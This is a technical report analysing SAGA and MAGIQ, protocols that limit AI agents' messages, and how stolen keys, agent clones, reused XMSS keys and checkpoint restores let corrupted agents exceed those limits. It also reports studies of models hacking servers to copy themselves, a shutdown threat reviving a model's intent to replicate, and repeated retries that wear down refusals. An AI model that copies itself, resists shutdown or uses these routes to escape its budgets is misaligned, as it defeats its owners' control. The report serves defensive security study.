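| Alice's calendar agent | 10 | 1 hour |
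| Carol's orchestrator | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Both | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The smaller message budget applies as long as one agent is honest. If Alice's agent is corrupted, the orchestrator can still enforce her limit because it has her signature on the chain's length. If the orchestrator is corrupted, Alice's agent enforces its own limit.

The time limit doesn't apply to a corrupted agent, probably because the owner signs the chain's end value and length but not the time limit, which appears only in the agent's own message. The orchestrator therefore has no signed record of the ten minutes Alice chose. Having her sign the time limit too would probably fix this, since MAGIQ already assumes agents have accurate clocks.

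MAGIQ's bound for one contact resembles SAGA's. A thief can send the messages left in the current session, plus the full budget of each remaining session. Fifteen sessions of ten messages again allow 150 messages. However, each new session also needs Alice's signature, which a thief working from another computer may not be able to get.

### What an outsider can conclude about a message

Avizheh and colleagues write that MAGIQ makes messages "publicly verifiably attributable" to the agent that sent them and to its owner. The analysis below of the published steps suggests that this is true of the message that opens a session but not of later messages.

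Suppose the orchestrator asks Bob's email agent to write part of the code for an attack, and Bob wants to prove to an investigator that it did. He hands over everything his agent has from the session, including the session key.

The investigator can verify from the opening message that the orchestrator, or someone with its key, opened this session with Bob's agent. The message is signed with the orchestrator's identity key and contains the last two values of the orchestrator's chain, and the end value depends on the session identifier and the name of Bob's agent. Carol's signature shows that her software approved the message budget. But the message, as the protocol describes it, contains no request.

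The later request for attack code carries only an authentication tag, not the orchestrator's signature. Bob's agent could have computed that tag for a request it had invented, so the investigator can conclude only that somebody with the session key wrote the message.

The message also reveals a value from the orchestrator's hash chain, but that value doesn't depend on the message's text. Bob's agent could therefore attach it to any other text and compute a new tag.

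At best, the chain values show how many messages the orchestrator sent, and even this is doubtful. Bob's agent recomputes the seed when the chain runs out. With the published formula, it could presumably do so at the start, generate the whole chain, and claim that the orchestrator had sent ten messages when the orchestrator had sent only one.

Carol would have even less evidence against Bob. In the published steps, the receiving agent never signs anything with its identity key during a session. Its first reply includes Bob's signature on its message budget, but an authentication tag protects the reply itself.

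If Bob trusts his own agent, he can still conclude that the request came from the orchestrator or from someone who had stolen its session data, because he knows his agent didn't write it. But he would have difficulty convincing anyone else of this.

TLS doesn't help him, because its authentication is what Avizheh and colleagues call non-transferable, meaning that one party can't use it to convince an outsider. In their formal model, accountability only means being able to identify a corrupted agent whose invalid message causes a session to abort. It doesn't cover a request for attack code that follows all the rules, because that request causes no abort.

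SAGA appears to give an outsider less evidence than MAGIQ does. Apart from the TLS handshake, its agents don't sign the opening of a conversation or their messages, and both agents can compute the key that encrypts the access token.

Bob's agent could protect itself by refusing sensitive requests unless the sender signs them. The added delay would probably be acceptable for occasional use. In the MAGIQ experiments, the initiating agent's part of the handshake, which includes signing the opening message, took about 4 milliseconds. The signature would identify the orchestrator's key, but Bob's agent couldn't tell whether Carol's agent or a thief had used it.

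### What the limits cost

Avizheh and colleagues compared the costs of the two systems, with up to ten requests per session.

| Cost | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an owner (owner's computer) | 0.002 s | 36.2 s |
| Registering an agent (owner's computer) | 0.015 s | 36.0 s |
| Overhead per task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |
| Data to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Data per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |

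MAGIQ's registration is slow because the owner's computer has to prepare a large tree of signing keys. Registration happens once for each owner and once for each agent, so Alice would wait a little over a minute to register herself and her calendar agent.

The overhead per task differs by only 11 milliseconds between SAGA and MAGIQ. The two agents were in Europe and Asia and the Provider was in the western United States, so most of the overhead came from contacting the Provider. Cryptography accounted for about 7 milliseconds in SAGA and 20 in MAGIQ. The language models took about 7 to 36 seconds per task, so MAGIQ's overhead was roughly 0.5% to 2.4% of the models' time. With an orchestrator and two other agents, the overhead rose to 0.336 seconds.

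MAGIQ's session setup takes about 42 times as much data as SAGA's, mainly because post-quantum certificates and signatures are large. The ratio falls to roughly 12 over a whole session with ten requests, which takes about 94 KB in MAGIQ and 8 KB in SAGA. An orchestrator has to set up a separate session with each agent, so contacting 14 agents would take about 1.2 MB before anyone sent a request.

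Once a session is open, MAGIQ is faster than SAGA. Its hashes and tags take each agent about 0.03 milliseconds per message, while SAGA's token operations take the initiator 1.44 milliseconds and the receiver 0.26.

Suppose an owner cuts the number of requests per session from ten to five, so that a thief has to return to the Provider twice as often. Based on these figures, the total overhead for 100 requests would rise from about 1.7 to 3.3 seconds in SAGA and from 1.8 to 3.5 seconds in MAGIQ. The data for setting up sessions would rise from 21 to 42 KB in SAGA and from about 0.9 to 1.8 MB in MAGIQ. The extra delay is small compared with the time the models take, so bandwidth is more likely than delay to discourage short sessions in MAGIQ, especially for an orchestrator that contacts many agents.

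## What a security proof promises when some agents are corrupted

The limits described so far come from reading the steps of SAGA and MAGIQ. Avizheh and colleagues also prove a theorem about MAGIQ in Canetti's 2001 universally composable (UC) security framework. A UC proof compares the protocol with an imaginary version that is secure by definition.

### The real world and the ideal world

In the real world, the agents run the protocol and the adversary attacks it. In the ideal world, the agents give their inputs to an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that carries out the task and returns the results. The simulator takes the adversary's place in the ideal world and has to produce everything the adversary would have seen in a real attack.

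A fourth program, the environment, stands for everything outside the protocol, such as the owners and other software. It chooses the honest agents' inputs, sees their outputs and can talk to the adversary at any time. At the end it guesses which world it is in. The protocol is UC-secure if, for every efficient adversary, there is an efficient simulator such that no efficient environment can tell the worlds apart. In symbols, the difference

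|Pr[it guesses "real" in the real world] − Pr[it guesses "real" in the ideal world]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c as the key length λ grows.

Suppose Alice's calendar agent tells Carol's orchestrator whether Alice is free by sending a 1 or a 0. The ideal functionality delivers the bit and reveals only that a one-bit message was sent. Now suppose the real protocol sends the bit unencrypted. The environment picks the bit at random, asks the adversary what crossed the network, and guesses "real" if the answer matches. The answer always matches in the real world, but only half the time in the ideal world, because the simulator doesn't know the bit. The difference is 1/2, so the protocol fails the test. If the agents encrypt the bit with a one-time pad, the network carries a random bit, which the simulator can imitate perfectly, and the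 difference falls to 0.

The environment may run other protocols at the same time, so a UC-secure protocol stays secure alongside them. Cryptographers can also prove a protocol secure once and then replace it with its ideal functionality in a larger proof. Avizheh and colleagues do this with sessions between two agents in their proof for tasks with several agents.

### Whom the theorem protects

A corrupted agent is also under adversarial control in the ideal world, where the simulator directs its interaction with the functionality. The corrupted calendar agent can falsely report that Alice is free at three in either world, so the lie doesn't help the environment tell them apart.

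The theorem therefore limits what a corrupted agent can do to honest agents, but it gives the corrupted agent's owner no assurance about that agent's own work. Avizheh and colleagues state this for a corrupted orchestrator, where the adversary may replace both the task and the result.

### MAGIQ's two-agent session

Suppose again that Alice allows her calendar agent 10 messages and 10 minutes with the orchestrator, while Carol allows 20 messages and an hour. The ideal functionality stores these limits and receives the task from the calendar agent. It then runs both agents' programs itself and passes each request and reply between them, so no outsider can alter or reorder a message. It checks that the Provider has authorised the session and that the session is within the message and time limits.

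If both agents are honest, the adversary learns only details such as the lengths of messages and the time each step takes. Even these may be informative when the agents are AIs, since message length could distinguish a one-word acceptance from a long apology. If one agent is corrupted, the adversary also learns both agents' limits.

A corrupted agent may change its own stated policy. An adversary that controls the calendar agent can replace Alice's limits of ten messages and ten minutes with 1,000 messages and a day. The functionality applies the lower limit in each case, so Carol's limits of 20 messages and one hour take effect. In the protocol, Alice's ten-message limit still holds because the orchestrator checks her signature on it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this because the functionality allows the adversary to raise the limit. Avizheh and colleagues could probably prove the stronger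 result by changing the functionality so that the adversary can lower the message limit but not raise it.

The functionality also identifies cheaters. If the calendar agent sends an invalid message, the simulator tells the functionality to abort, and the functionality announces which agent is corrupted. It can do this because it has the list of corrupted agents from the start, whereas a real orchestrator has to judge from what it receives. A bad authentication tag on a TLS connection with the calendar agent is good evidence against that agent, but silence is not, because the adversary controls the network and could have dropped an honest agent's messages.

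### Mismatches between the functionality and the protocol

The theorem guarantees only what the functionality specifies, and the published functionalities differ from the protocol in two ways that affect the limits. These comparisons are this report's own analysis, and Avizheh and colleagues do not raise them.

One difference between the functionality and the protocol is how many sessions they allow. The functionality for contact permissions starts a counter at B, the lower of the two owners' limits, and subtracts one for each session. It grants a session whenever the counter is at most B. Since the counter starts at B and only falls, this condition always holds, and the functionality never refuses. In the protocol, the Provider refuses once the counter reaches zero.

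The other difference is in how messages are counted. The session functionality counts requests and replies together, while in the protocol each agent has its own hash chain. With a limit of ten and a counter that starts at zero, the functionality stops after 11 messages in total, whereas the protocol lets each agent send about ten. An environment could set a task that needs eight requests and eight replies, which would finish in the real world and fail in the ideal one.

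The theorem as literally stated is false in both cases. Both errors look like slips that a small correction would fix, and neither is an attack on the protocol. But they show that readers have to check the functionality line by line to know what the proof establishes.

### A corrupted agent meets an honest one

The proof for two-agent sessions has three cases: both agents are honest, only the initiator is corrupted, or only the responder is. Suppose the adversary controls the calendar agent, which opens a session with the honest orchestrator. The simulator has to play the orchestrator convincingly:

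1. The calendar agent sends its opening message, with its random value r₁, its limits, the first two values of its hash chain, and the signatures. The simulator enters the limits in the functionality as the agent's policy.
2. The simulator checks the signatures of the Provider, Alice and the agent. It can do this because it created the keys when it imitated registration.
3. It needs to know the task. The session identifier contains a hash of the task, and the simulator can search the adversary's queries to the hash function for the matching input. It passes the task to the functionality.
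4. The functionality reveals the orchestrator's limits. The simulator picks r₂, computes the session key H(r₁, r₂), builds a hash chain of the right length and replies with a valid tag.
5. For each later request, the simulator checks the tag and the next chain value. If either is wrong, it makes the functionality abort. Otherwise it runs the orchestrator's program on the request and returns the answer.
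6. Once the count or the clock passes the limit, the functionality stops, and the simulator ends the session as the orchestrator would.

If the simulation works as intended, the calendar agent can expose it only by making the real orchestrator accept something it should reject. One way would be to forge Alice's signature on a longer chain, which the proof assumes is infeasible.

Step 5 has two weak points. One is that the published simulator programs the idealised hash function so that the new chain value hashes to the previous one, instead of looking up whether it does. If the agent had invented the value, this could make it valid, whereas the real orchestrator would reject it. A simple lookup would avoid the problem.

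The other weak point matters more for AI agents. The simulator answers a request by running the honest orchestrator's program. If that program includes the orchestrator's private notes, the simulator has access to secrets it shouldn't have, and the proof can't show that the calendar agent learns nothing beyond the replies. If the program excludes the notes, the simulator can't answer questions about them. Language models also often choose words at random, so the simulator and the functionality might give different replies to the same request. Avizheh and colleagues could avoid both difficulties by having the functionality give the simulator each reply addressed to the corrupted agent.

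The paper leaves to a full version the detailed argument that the two worlds look alike, so the published proof is closer to a careful outline.

### What the theorem rests on

Besides static corruption, the theorem depends on several assumptions about the cryptography and the trusted parties.

- Nobody can forge a signature. MAGIQ's experiments use XMSS, a signature scheme that is safe only if the signer never uses the same one-time key twice. An honest owner who restores a laptop from a backup could break this rule by accident.
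- The clock, the owners and the Provider can be trusted, as in the attacker model. The proof places no limit on what the Provider can learn from its records.
- TLS behaves as an ideal channel. Avizheh and colleagues take this channel from a 2008 analysis of TLS and assume that the post-quantum version matches it too.
- The certificate authority keeps one permanent record for each identity. Its functionality allows no changes or revocation, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose owner replaces its TLS key after a theft.

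The proof also treats hash functions as random oracles. A random oracle is an imaginary public function that returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Avizheh and colleagues model the authentication code and the function that produces the chain seeds the same way. This doesn't remove the earlier doubt about the seeds, because anyone who knows the inputs can query the oracle for the output.

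The paper's adversary has a quantum computer, so it can evaluate a hash on many inputs in superposition. The simulator can't simply write down such a query, as it does with ordinary queries in step 3. Cryptographers have developed techniques for this problem, but the published proof doesn't use them. A quantum computer also makes it easier to find an input with a given hash output, though the chance remains tiny. For a 256-bit hash, an attacker who tries q inputs succeeds with probability of about q/2²⁵⁶ on an ordinary computer and roughly q²/2²⁵⁶ on a quantum one. With q = 2⁶⁴, these are 2⁻¹⁹² and 2⁻¹²⁸.

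Avizheh and colleagues analyse one protocol at a time and rely on composition to combine the results. Canetti's basic composition theorem applies to protocols with separate secrets, but these protocols share one because Alice uses the same signing key at registration and in every session. Extensions of the theorem cover shared secrets, though the published proof doesn't show how they would apply here.

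### Corruption patterns in tasks with several agents

For tasks that an orchestrator divides among other agents, the proof again has three cases: no agent is corrupted, only the orchestrator is, or all the responders are. If Carol's orchestrator contacts Alice's and Bob's agents, the proof covers three of the 2³ = 8 possible sets of corrupted agents, and with ten responders it covers three of 2,048.

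The omitted cases include the one that seems most likely in practice, where one responder is corrupted and the others are honest. The proof probably extends to this case because the simulator handles each responder's session separately. Extending it to cover a corrupted orchestrator together with a corrupted responder is harder. MAGIQ guarantees nothing about the session between those two, but an honest third agent should still enforce the limits of its own session.

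An adversary who corrupts an orchestrator can also replace the orchestrator's limits in the functionality, including the total for the whole task. If Carol allows 40 messages, the adversary can enter 400, and the theorem then guarantees only the individual responders' limits. In the planned version of the protocol, Carol's signature on the hash chains still enforces her total of 40.

For tasks that the orchestrator can't plan in advance, Avizheh and colleagues leave the complete proof to the full version of their paper. The suspected attack, in which a thief reuses a single-use signing key to send 200 messages instead of 50, applies to exactly these tasks. It wouldn't contradict the functionality, because the functionality lets the adversary raise the total to 200.

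The model includes the orchestrator's messages to Bob's agent but not the messages Bob's agent might send to others to get an answer. Avizheh and colleagues leave those out because they would make the analysis very complex.

### Whether the model needs clones

MAGIQ's attacker model lets the adversary clone a corrupted agent, but none of the functionalities mentions clones. They identify an agent by its name and attributes and cannot record how many copies are running.

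This omission doesn't seem to weaken the protection of honest agents. The adversary can already send any message in the corrupted agent's name, from anywhere and at any time. One program could do anything ten clones could do together by running all ten and choosing which message to send next. A theorem that holds against every efficient adversary therefore covers the clones, as long as they keep the original's identity. Clones with new identities would have to register, and the registration functionality accepts agents only from an owner with a valid password.

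The model does need to represent clones in two other cases. If a thief copies Alice's agent and leaves the original running, the functionality treats both as one corrupted agent, so the theorem can't describe any protection for the original. Alice might also run two honest copies, such as one on a laptop and one on a phone, which could use the same signing key or counter without coordinating. The functionality can't represent two honest agents with one name.

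### What SAGA's evidence adds

Besides the eight implemented attacks, Syros and colleagues report formal models of SAGA in their conference slides. They built the models with Verifpal and ProVerif, which analyse protocols automatically, and list three properties as proven: authentication of agent registration, authentication of communication between agents, and secrecy of that communication.

Both programs use symbolic models, which assume that encryption is perfect, so only the right key can decrypt a message. The adversary can intercept messages and build new ones from the parts it knows. The programs search for a sequence of messages that breaks a stated property, and ProVerif can cover an unlimited number of sessions.

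A symbolic model leaves out anything not covered by its rules, such as message lengths or unusual mathematical cases. For example, a few public values in X25519, the form of Diffie–Hellman that SAGA uses, always produce a shared secret of zero, and a simple model would miss an attack based on them. Symbolic tools also tend to handle changing counters and clocks poorly, and SAGA uses these to limit a corrupted agent.

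The three properties don't include those limits. Avizheh and colleagues likewise criticize SAGA's ProVerif proofs for covering the basic security of messages but not the enforcement of owners' policies. The slides describe an adversary on the network but don't mention one that has stolen an agent's keys. The case that SAGA protects against corrupted agents therefore rests mainly on the eight attacks and on the informal argument Syros and colleagues give for each threat.

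| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented attacks (SAGA) | The software stops these attempts | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Symbolic analysis (SAGA) | No attack exists within the model's rules | Properties nobody stated, and weaknesses in the cryptography |
| UC proof (MAGIQ) | Every efficient attack is covered, under the assumptions | Errors in the functionality or the software |

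These kinds of evidence could complement each other in testing the suspected weaknesses in both systems. A symbolic analysis could find the suspected way around SAGA's contact policy, but only if it gave the adversary the stolen one-time keys and checked whether the policy still held. In MAGIQ, a short program that reused a signing key with two honest agents would show whether the message total holds. Avizheh and colleagues measured the software's speed and data use but report no attacks on it.

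Of the three, only a UC proof could rule out all efficient attacks on the message limits, including those nobody has thought of. But MAGIQ's published proof has gaps, so for now it is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests.

### An honest agent that says yes

Even a complete proof wouldn't cover what an honest agent can be persuaded to do. Suppose the corrupted calendar agent writes to the orchestrator, "To book the right room, I need the draft budget." The message has a valid tag and is within the limit, and the orchestrator's language model sends the budget. In the ideal world, the functionality runs the same orchestrator on the same request and gets the same result. The environment therefore can't distinguish the two worlds, and the theorem holds even though the adversary has obtained Carol's budget.

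Chu makes a general version of this objection. He divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its coordination with other agents, and argues that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. In one of his examples, a compromised agent spreads malicious instructions through peers that trust it, and signatures and message counts would still look normal.

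The limits don't depend on detecting anything, so they are still of some use even though Chu's objection about detection is right. The orchestrator refuses the 21st message whether or not it has flagged any of the first 20, though a single harmful request can still get through.

Cryptographers could extend the functionality to cover some of these harms. For example, they could add the rule "never send the budget outside the finance team", which is precise enough provided that ordinary code enforces it and the file carries a reliable label. They couldn't add a general rule against harmful requests, because nobody can define a harmful request precisely enough for the functionality to check.

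## Copies of a corrupted agent

An adversary who holds an agent's keys and state can run as many copies of the agent as their computers can support. Syros and colleagues argue that this does little harm in SAGA, because a clone can do only what the original could. The argument is partly right, but it depends on other parties keeping accurate counts, and copying can cause miscounts.

### How copies arise

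If a thief copies Alice's calendar agent to another computer, the clone runs alongside the original. Both start with the same keys, counters and memory, but their states diverge as they receive different messages.

An agent can also copy itself, either because an adversary tells it to or because its model decides to. The original and the copy may then cooperate, for example by passing each other new access tokens.

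Operators copy agents to handle more work. If Bob's company gets too much email for one agent, it might run three copies and send each request to whichever is free. The three programs then share one identity, even though nobody has attacked anything. SAGA's definitions allow an owner only one instance of an agent on each device, but no step in the protocol enforces this limit.

Restoring a backup brings back an earlier version of an agent. Even if only one copy runs at a time, other agents have now dealt with two versions whose records disagree. Some platforms also let developers start several copies from one backup. For example, E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud environments, saves an environment's files, memory and running programs, and a developer can create many new environments from that backup (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Safe to Resume?*).

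### Whether models can copy themselves

Early tests of self-replication gave models substantial help. Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the open model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts, but it already had access to the target computer. RepliBench, a benchmark from the same year, tested the skills needed for replication separately, such as obtaining computers and copying model weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, but the benchmark didn't test whether it could do them all in sequence.

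*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could hack a server and run a copied model on it. The servers were deliberately vulnerable and had no other defences. A run counted as successful if the copied model answered requests on the new machine. Leaving out runs in which the model refused, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GPT-5.4 reached 33%. These models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open model. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

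On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported tests on poorly secured household devices, such as Android TV boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence when the researchers removed some of the security steps. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to finish the sequence. Anthropic expected them to complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

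*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment on whether agents managing the load on a group of servers would copy themselves without being told to. Larger models had a higher risk of self-replication than smaller ones in the same family, and models that reasoned explicitly tended to show more restraint. A threat of shutdown could revive a model's intent to replicate even when its instructions prohibited replication.

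These experiments measured how well models copy models, but an agent's identity is much easier to copy. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the keys, prompts and notes of Alice's agent might fit in a few megabytes. If her agent uses a hosted model, a clone needs only those files and a key to the hosting service. The failures in these tests are therefore only weak evidence that agents are hard to clone.

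### The argument that a clone gains nothing

The argument that Syros and colleagues make has four premises:

- A clone can't register as a new agent.
- It therefore draws on the same allowances as its parent.
- The Provider and honest agents keep count of those allowances.
- Nobody can use a single-use secret twice.

If all four conditions hold, copying the agent doesn't change the total number of requests that can be sent. The calendar agent's 15 one-time keys, at ten requests each, allow 150 requests to the orchestrator, however many copies send them.

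SAGA's bar on registration is fairly strong, but it depends on Alice's credentials. A human check stops an agent from opening an account, though Alice passes it only once. To add an agent later, she logs in with her password, signs the agent's details with her key and obtains a certificate for it. An agent that had found her password and signing key on her laptop could do the same without facing a human check, unless the certificate authority required one. Syros and colleagues assume that owners' credentials are safe, so this isn't a flaw within their model, but Alice has to keep hers where her agent can't read them.

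Clones share their parent's allowances because the counters are tied to names and tokens, not to the number of programs using them. This holds only if the receiving agent checks and lowers the count in a single step. Otherwise, if two clones simultaneously present a token with one request left, the agent may check both requests before lowering the count and accept both. An attacker with clones can deliberately cause this error, known as a race condition.

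The premises that counting is honest and that each secret is used only once are less reliable than the others. Both depend on somebody remembering what has already happened, and a copy of the agent made before those events has no memory of them.

### What clones gain within the limits

SAGA's limits cap how many requests an agent can send, but not how quickly. Suppose 20 agents each accept up to 150 requests from the calendar agent, and its model spends five seconds on each. A single copy sending requests one at a time needs a little over four hours to send all 3,000, while 20 copies working in parallel need twelve and a half minutes. If Alice notices the theft after an hour and blocks the agent, the single copy will have sent 720 requests and the 20 copies will have sent them all. One program with enough computing power could send them just as fast, so the gain comes from the extra computers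 and not from any weakness in the protocol.

Clones can also keep running after the original has stopped. In SAGA, Alice can stop her agent by uninstalling it or by deactivating it at the Provider. Uninstalling it from her laptop does not affect a copy in a data centre. Deactivation is more useful because all the copies share one name, so the Provider will refuse new one-time keys to all of them. Air and colleagues point out that defenders have no such central control over a model that spreads by itself, and have to disable every copy. A deactivated clone keeps running, and it can still use any passwords it holds for services outside SAGA.

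Copying an agent also lets the adversary obscure who acted, because a signature doesn't show which copy made it. Alice may get the blame for a clone's request. She could also make a harmful request herself and blame a clone, and Bob couldn't prove otherwise.

### The registered device and address

When Alice registers her agent, she signs a record of its device name, IP address and port. Syros and colleagues write that registration binds the agent to a specific device. If other agents checked where a message came from, they could detect some clones, but the published steps of SAGA and MAGIQ include no such check.

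In SAGA, the calendar agent sends its registered details to the orchestrator, which verifies the Provider's signature on them. The orchestrator doesn't compare the registered address with the address of the connection. MAGIQ's agents also include these details in the message that opens a session, and the recipient doesn't compare the addresses either. The signature therefore proves which device Alice registered, but not that the message came from it.

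The address matters more when other agents contact the calendar agent, because they connect to the address Alice registered. A clone at another address won't receive their messages unless the adversary can redirect network traffic, as the adversary in MAGIQ can.

SAGA could easily check the IP address of incoming connections, since it already assumes that every agent has a public one. The check would stop a thief who works from another network, but not one who controls Alice's laptop. It would also lock Alice out whenever she took the laptop to a café. A key that can't leave the laptop's hardware would be stronger evidence of which device sent a message.

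### Copies of single-use signing keys

The remaining failures here come from analysis of the published protocols, and Avizheh and colleagues don't describe them. One involves the single-use signing keys that Carol gives her orchestrator for tasks it can't plan in advance. A thief can exceed her message budget by using a key twice, but clones can exceed it even if each uses every key only once.

Suppose Carol issues four keys for chains of 25 messages, which gives a budget of 4 × 25 = 100. An adversary makes five copies of the orchestrator before it has used any of the keys. Each copy uses each key once, always with an agent that no other copy has contacted. Together the copies contact 20 agents and send

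5 × 4 × 25 = 500 messages.

Each copy's records show 100 messages and no reuse, and every recipient's checks succeed. Someone would have to compare several recipients' chains to see that the same key had signed five of them, and MAGIQ has no step for this comparison. The Provider has to permit all 20 sessions, but it isn't told which signing key each session uses. The same key reuse could happen without an attacker if Carol's company ran five copies of the orchestrator for capacity and gave each the same batch.

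MAGIQ's version for planned tasks also resists this attack, because each chain already names its recipient when Carol signs the tree. Five copies of the orchestrator would hold the same four chains, so together they could still send only 100 messages. If one chain is for Bob's email agent, all five copies have to share its 25 messages, because Bob's agent accepts each value only once.

Carol could get similar protection for unplanned tasks by giving the Provider a list of the single-use public keys. The Provider would name a different key in each permission it signs, and recipients would reject chains signed with any key but the one named.

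This weakness is older than language models. *A Public-key based Information Management Model for Mobile Agents* (Rodríguez and Sobrado) discusses programs that travelled from one computer to another to collect data. In some schemes, the program carried a set of keys and deleted each one after using it to protect a single message. A hostile computer early in the route could copy the unused keys and give them to another hostile computer further along. The second computer could then forge the data from every computer between them, even though the program had deleted each key after use.

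### When the honest agent has copies

SAGA and MAGIQ rely on the honest agent at the other end to keep count, so copies of that agent can also weaken the limits. For example, Bob's email agent could run on two servers that don't share their records, with a corrupted orchestrator able to reach both.

In MAGIQ, the orchestrator opens a session with one server and sends the ten messages that its chain allows. It then presents the same permission and chain to the other server, which has no record of either and accepts another ten. With R servers, the orchestrator can send R × Q messages on a budget of Q. Putting the recipient's name in the chain doesn't prevent this, because both servers use the same name.

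SAGA has a similar problem. Both servers hold the secret halves of the email agent's one-time keys, so an attacker could present each public key to both servers and receive a token from each. Fifteen keys would then yield 30 tokens, enough for 300 requests instead of 150.

Bob's company could prevent this by having the servers share one set of records or always sending a given agent to the same server. It could also register each server as a separate agent. That would still raise the total, but Bob could set each server's limit with that in mind.

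### Why copied XMSS keys allow forgery

Duplicated state can cause a more serious failure in XMSS (standardised in RFC 8391), the signature scheme that MAGIQ's experiments use for agents' identity keys. XMSS combines many one-time keys under a single public key. The signer keeps an index of the next unused key and advances it after each signature. Two copies of an agent start with the same index, so they sign their next messages with the same one-time key.

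Using a one-time key twice is dangerous because each signature reveals part of the secret. In a simplified version of the scheme, the secret consists of two random values, x and y, and the message is a number d from 0 to 15. Let Hᵈ(x) be the result of hashing x d times. The public key consists of H¹⁵(x) and H¹⁵(y). To sign d, the agent reveals

Hᵈ(x) and H¹⁵⁻ᵈ(y).

The recipient hashes the x value another 15 − d times and the y value another d times, then compares the results with the public key.

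Suppose the agent signs 5 and reveals H⁵(x) and H¹⁰(y). A forger who wants a signature on 7 needs H⁷(x) and H⁸(y). Hashing H⁵(x) twice gives H⁷(x), but getting H⁸(y) from H¹⁰(y) would require inverting the hash function, which is infeasible. Now suppose a clone uses the same key to sign 9, revealing H⁹(x) and H⁶(y). The forger can take H⁵(x) from the original's signature and H⁶(y) from the clone's, hash each twice, and get a valid signature on 7. The same method works for 6 and 8.

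In MAGIQ's version of XMSS, the signer treats a 256-bit hash as 64 numbers of this kind and adds a few more as a check. A forger needs a message whose numbers are all within reach. After two signatures with the same key, roughly one random message in 10 billion meets this condition, ignoring the check numbers. The check numbers make forgery harder, but the search still seems feasible for an ordinary computer.

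If a thief's clone signs an opening message to Bob's agent while Alice's original signs one to the orchestrator, anyone who obtains both signatures may be able to forge a third, even if they stole nothing themselves. The forged signature wouldn't be enough to open a session, but it could falsely implicate Alice's agent. Duplicating Alice's own XMSS key would be worse, because she uses it to approve message budgets.

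For this reason, NIST's guidance on such schemes, SP 800-208, requires signers to keep their keys in hardware that never exports them. MAGIQ assumes trusted hardware for owners' signing software, but its agents store their own keys locally. An operator who needs several copies of an agent could give each a separate range of indexes, but this wouldn't stop a thief's clone from reusing them. Using ML-DSA for identity keys, as MAGIQ does for TLS, would avoid the problem because ML-DSA has no index to duplicate. A thief who copied the key could still sign as the agent, but the clone's signatures wouldn't let anyone else do so.

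### Restoring a checkpoint

Agent software often saves checkpoints, which are records of the agent's state that it can return to after an error. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's state but not the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that exploit this difference.

In one attack, an agent pays Bob $500 and then asks a service he controls to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent pays again. A bank can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the language model generates a new number after the restore, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services, using the agent software Claude Code and the model Qwen3-32B. Duplicate transactions occurred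 in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without a restore.

The other attack reuses a single-use approval. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A malicious employee then restores the agent to the point just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the signature on the approval, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals. The test was very small, but the result is expected because a server without a list can't distinguish a used approval from a new one.

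Wu and colleagues demonstrated related attacks on three agent frameworks. In LangGraph, a single approval led to two payments. In Cline, an agent that had permission to set up email forwarding only on a test mailbox set it up on a real one. In Hermes, an agent removed malware from a software project and passed a security check, then reverted to the infected files but kept the passing result. None of these attacks required the adversary to alter a checkpoint or the software that restored it.

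Repeated restores can also weaken a check that relies on a model's judgement, because the model does not remember its earlier refusals. Wu and colleagues call this retry amplification. If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it agrees at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The effect on MAGIQ's message budgets depends on which agent is restored to an earlier state. Suppose Alice's calendar agent has sent Carol's orchestrator seven of its ten messages. If Alice restores the calendar agent to its state after the third message, it will reveal chain values that it has already used. The orchestrator will reject them because its own count is still at seven, so the calendar agent stays within its budget. But if Carol restores the orchestrator to that point, it loses its record of the last four messages, and a corrupted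 calendar agent can use those four values again.

An adversary who can crash the orchestrator could force repeated restores. If the budget is ten messages and the checkpoint always dates from the third, each restore allows seven more. An adversary who uses up the budget each time will have sent 10 + 5 × 7 = 45 messages after five restores.

The session's time limit still applies after a restore, because the orchestrator stores it as a fixed clock time. But restoring a checkpoint from before the session began would also erase the orchestrator's record of the Provider's permission. The adversary could then reuse the old permission to reopen the session with a new time limit, because the published permission has no expiry date. In SAGA, restoring an old checkpoint could bring back one-time keys that the receiving agent had used and deleted.

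Starting several copies from one saved memory may also duplicate random numbers. For example, two copies of the calendar agent might choose the same r₁. In MAGIQ, their session keys would still differ as long as the agents they contacted chose fresh values for r₂, because each key depends on r₁ and r₂.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record outside the agent of every irreversible action. If the restored agent repeats a payment, the system returns the recorded reply instead of paying again. A second language model decides whether two requests mean the same thing, and it could make errors of its own. Zheng and colleagues haven't tested this defence. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) adds a formal specification of how agents should resume, tests five frameworks against it and provides a fix for the software that saves and loads checkpoints.

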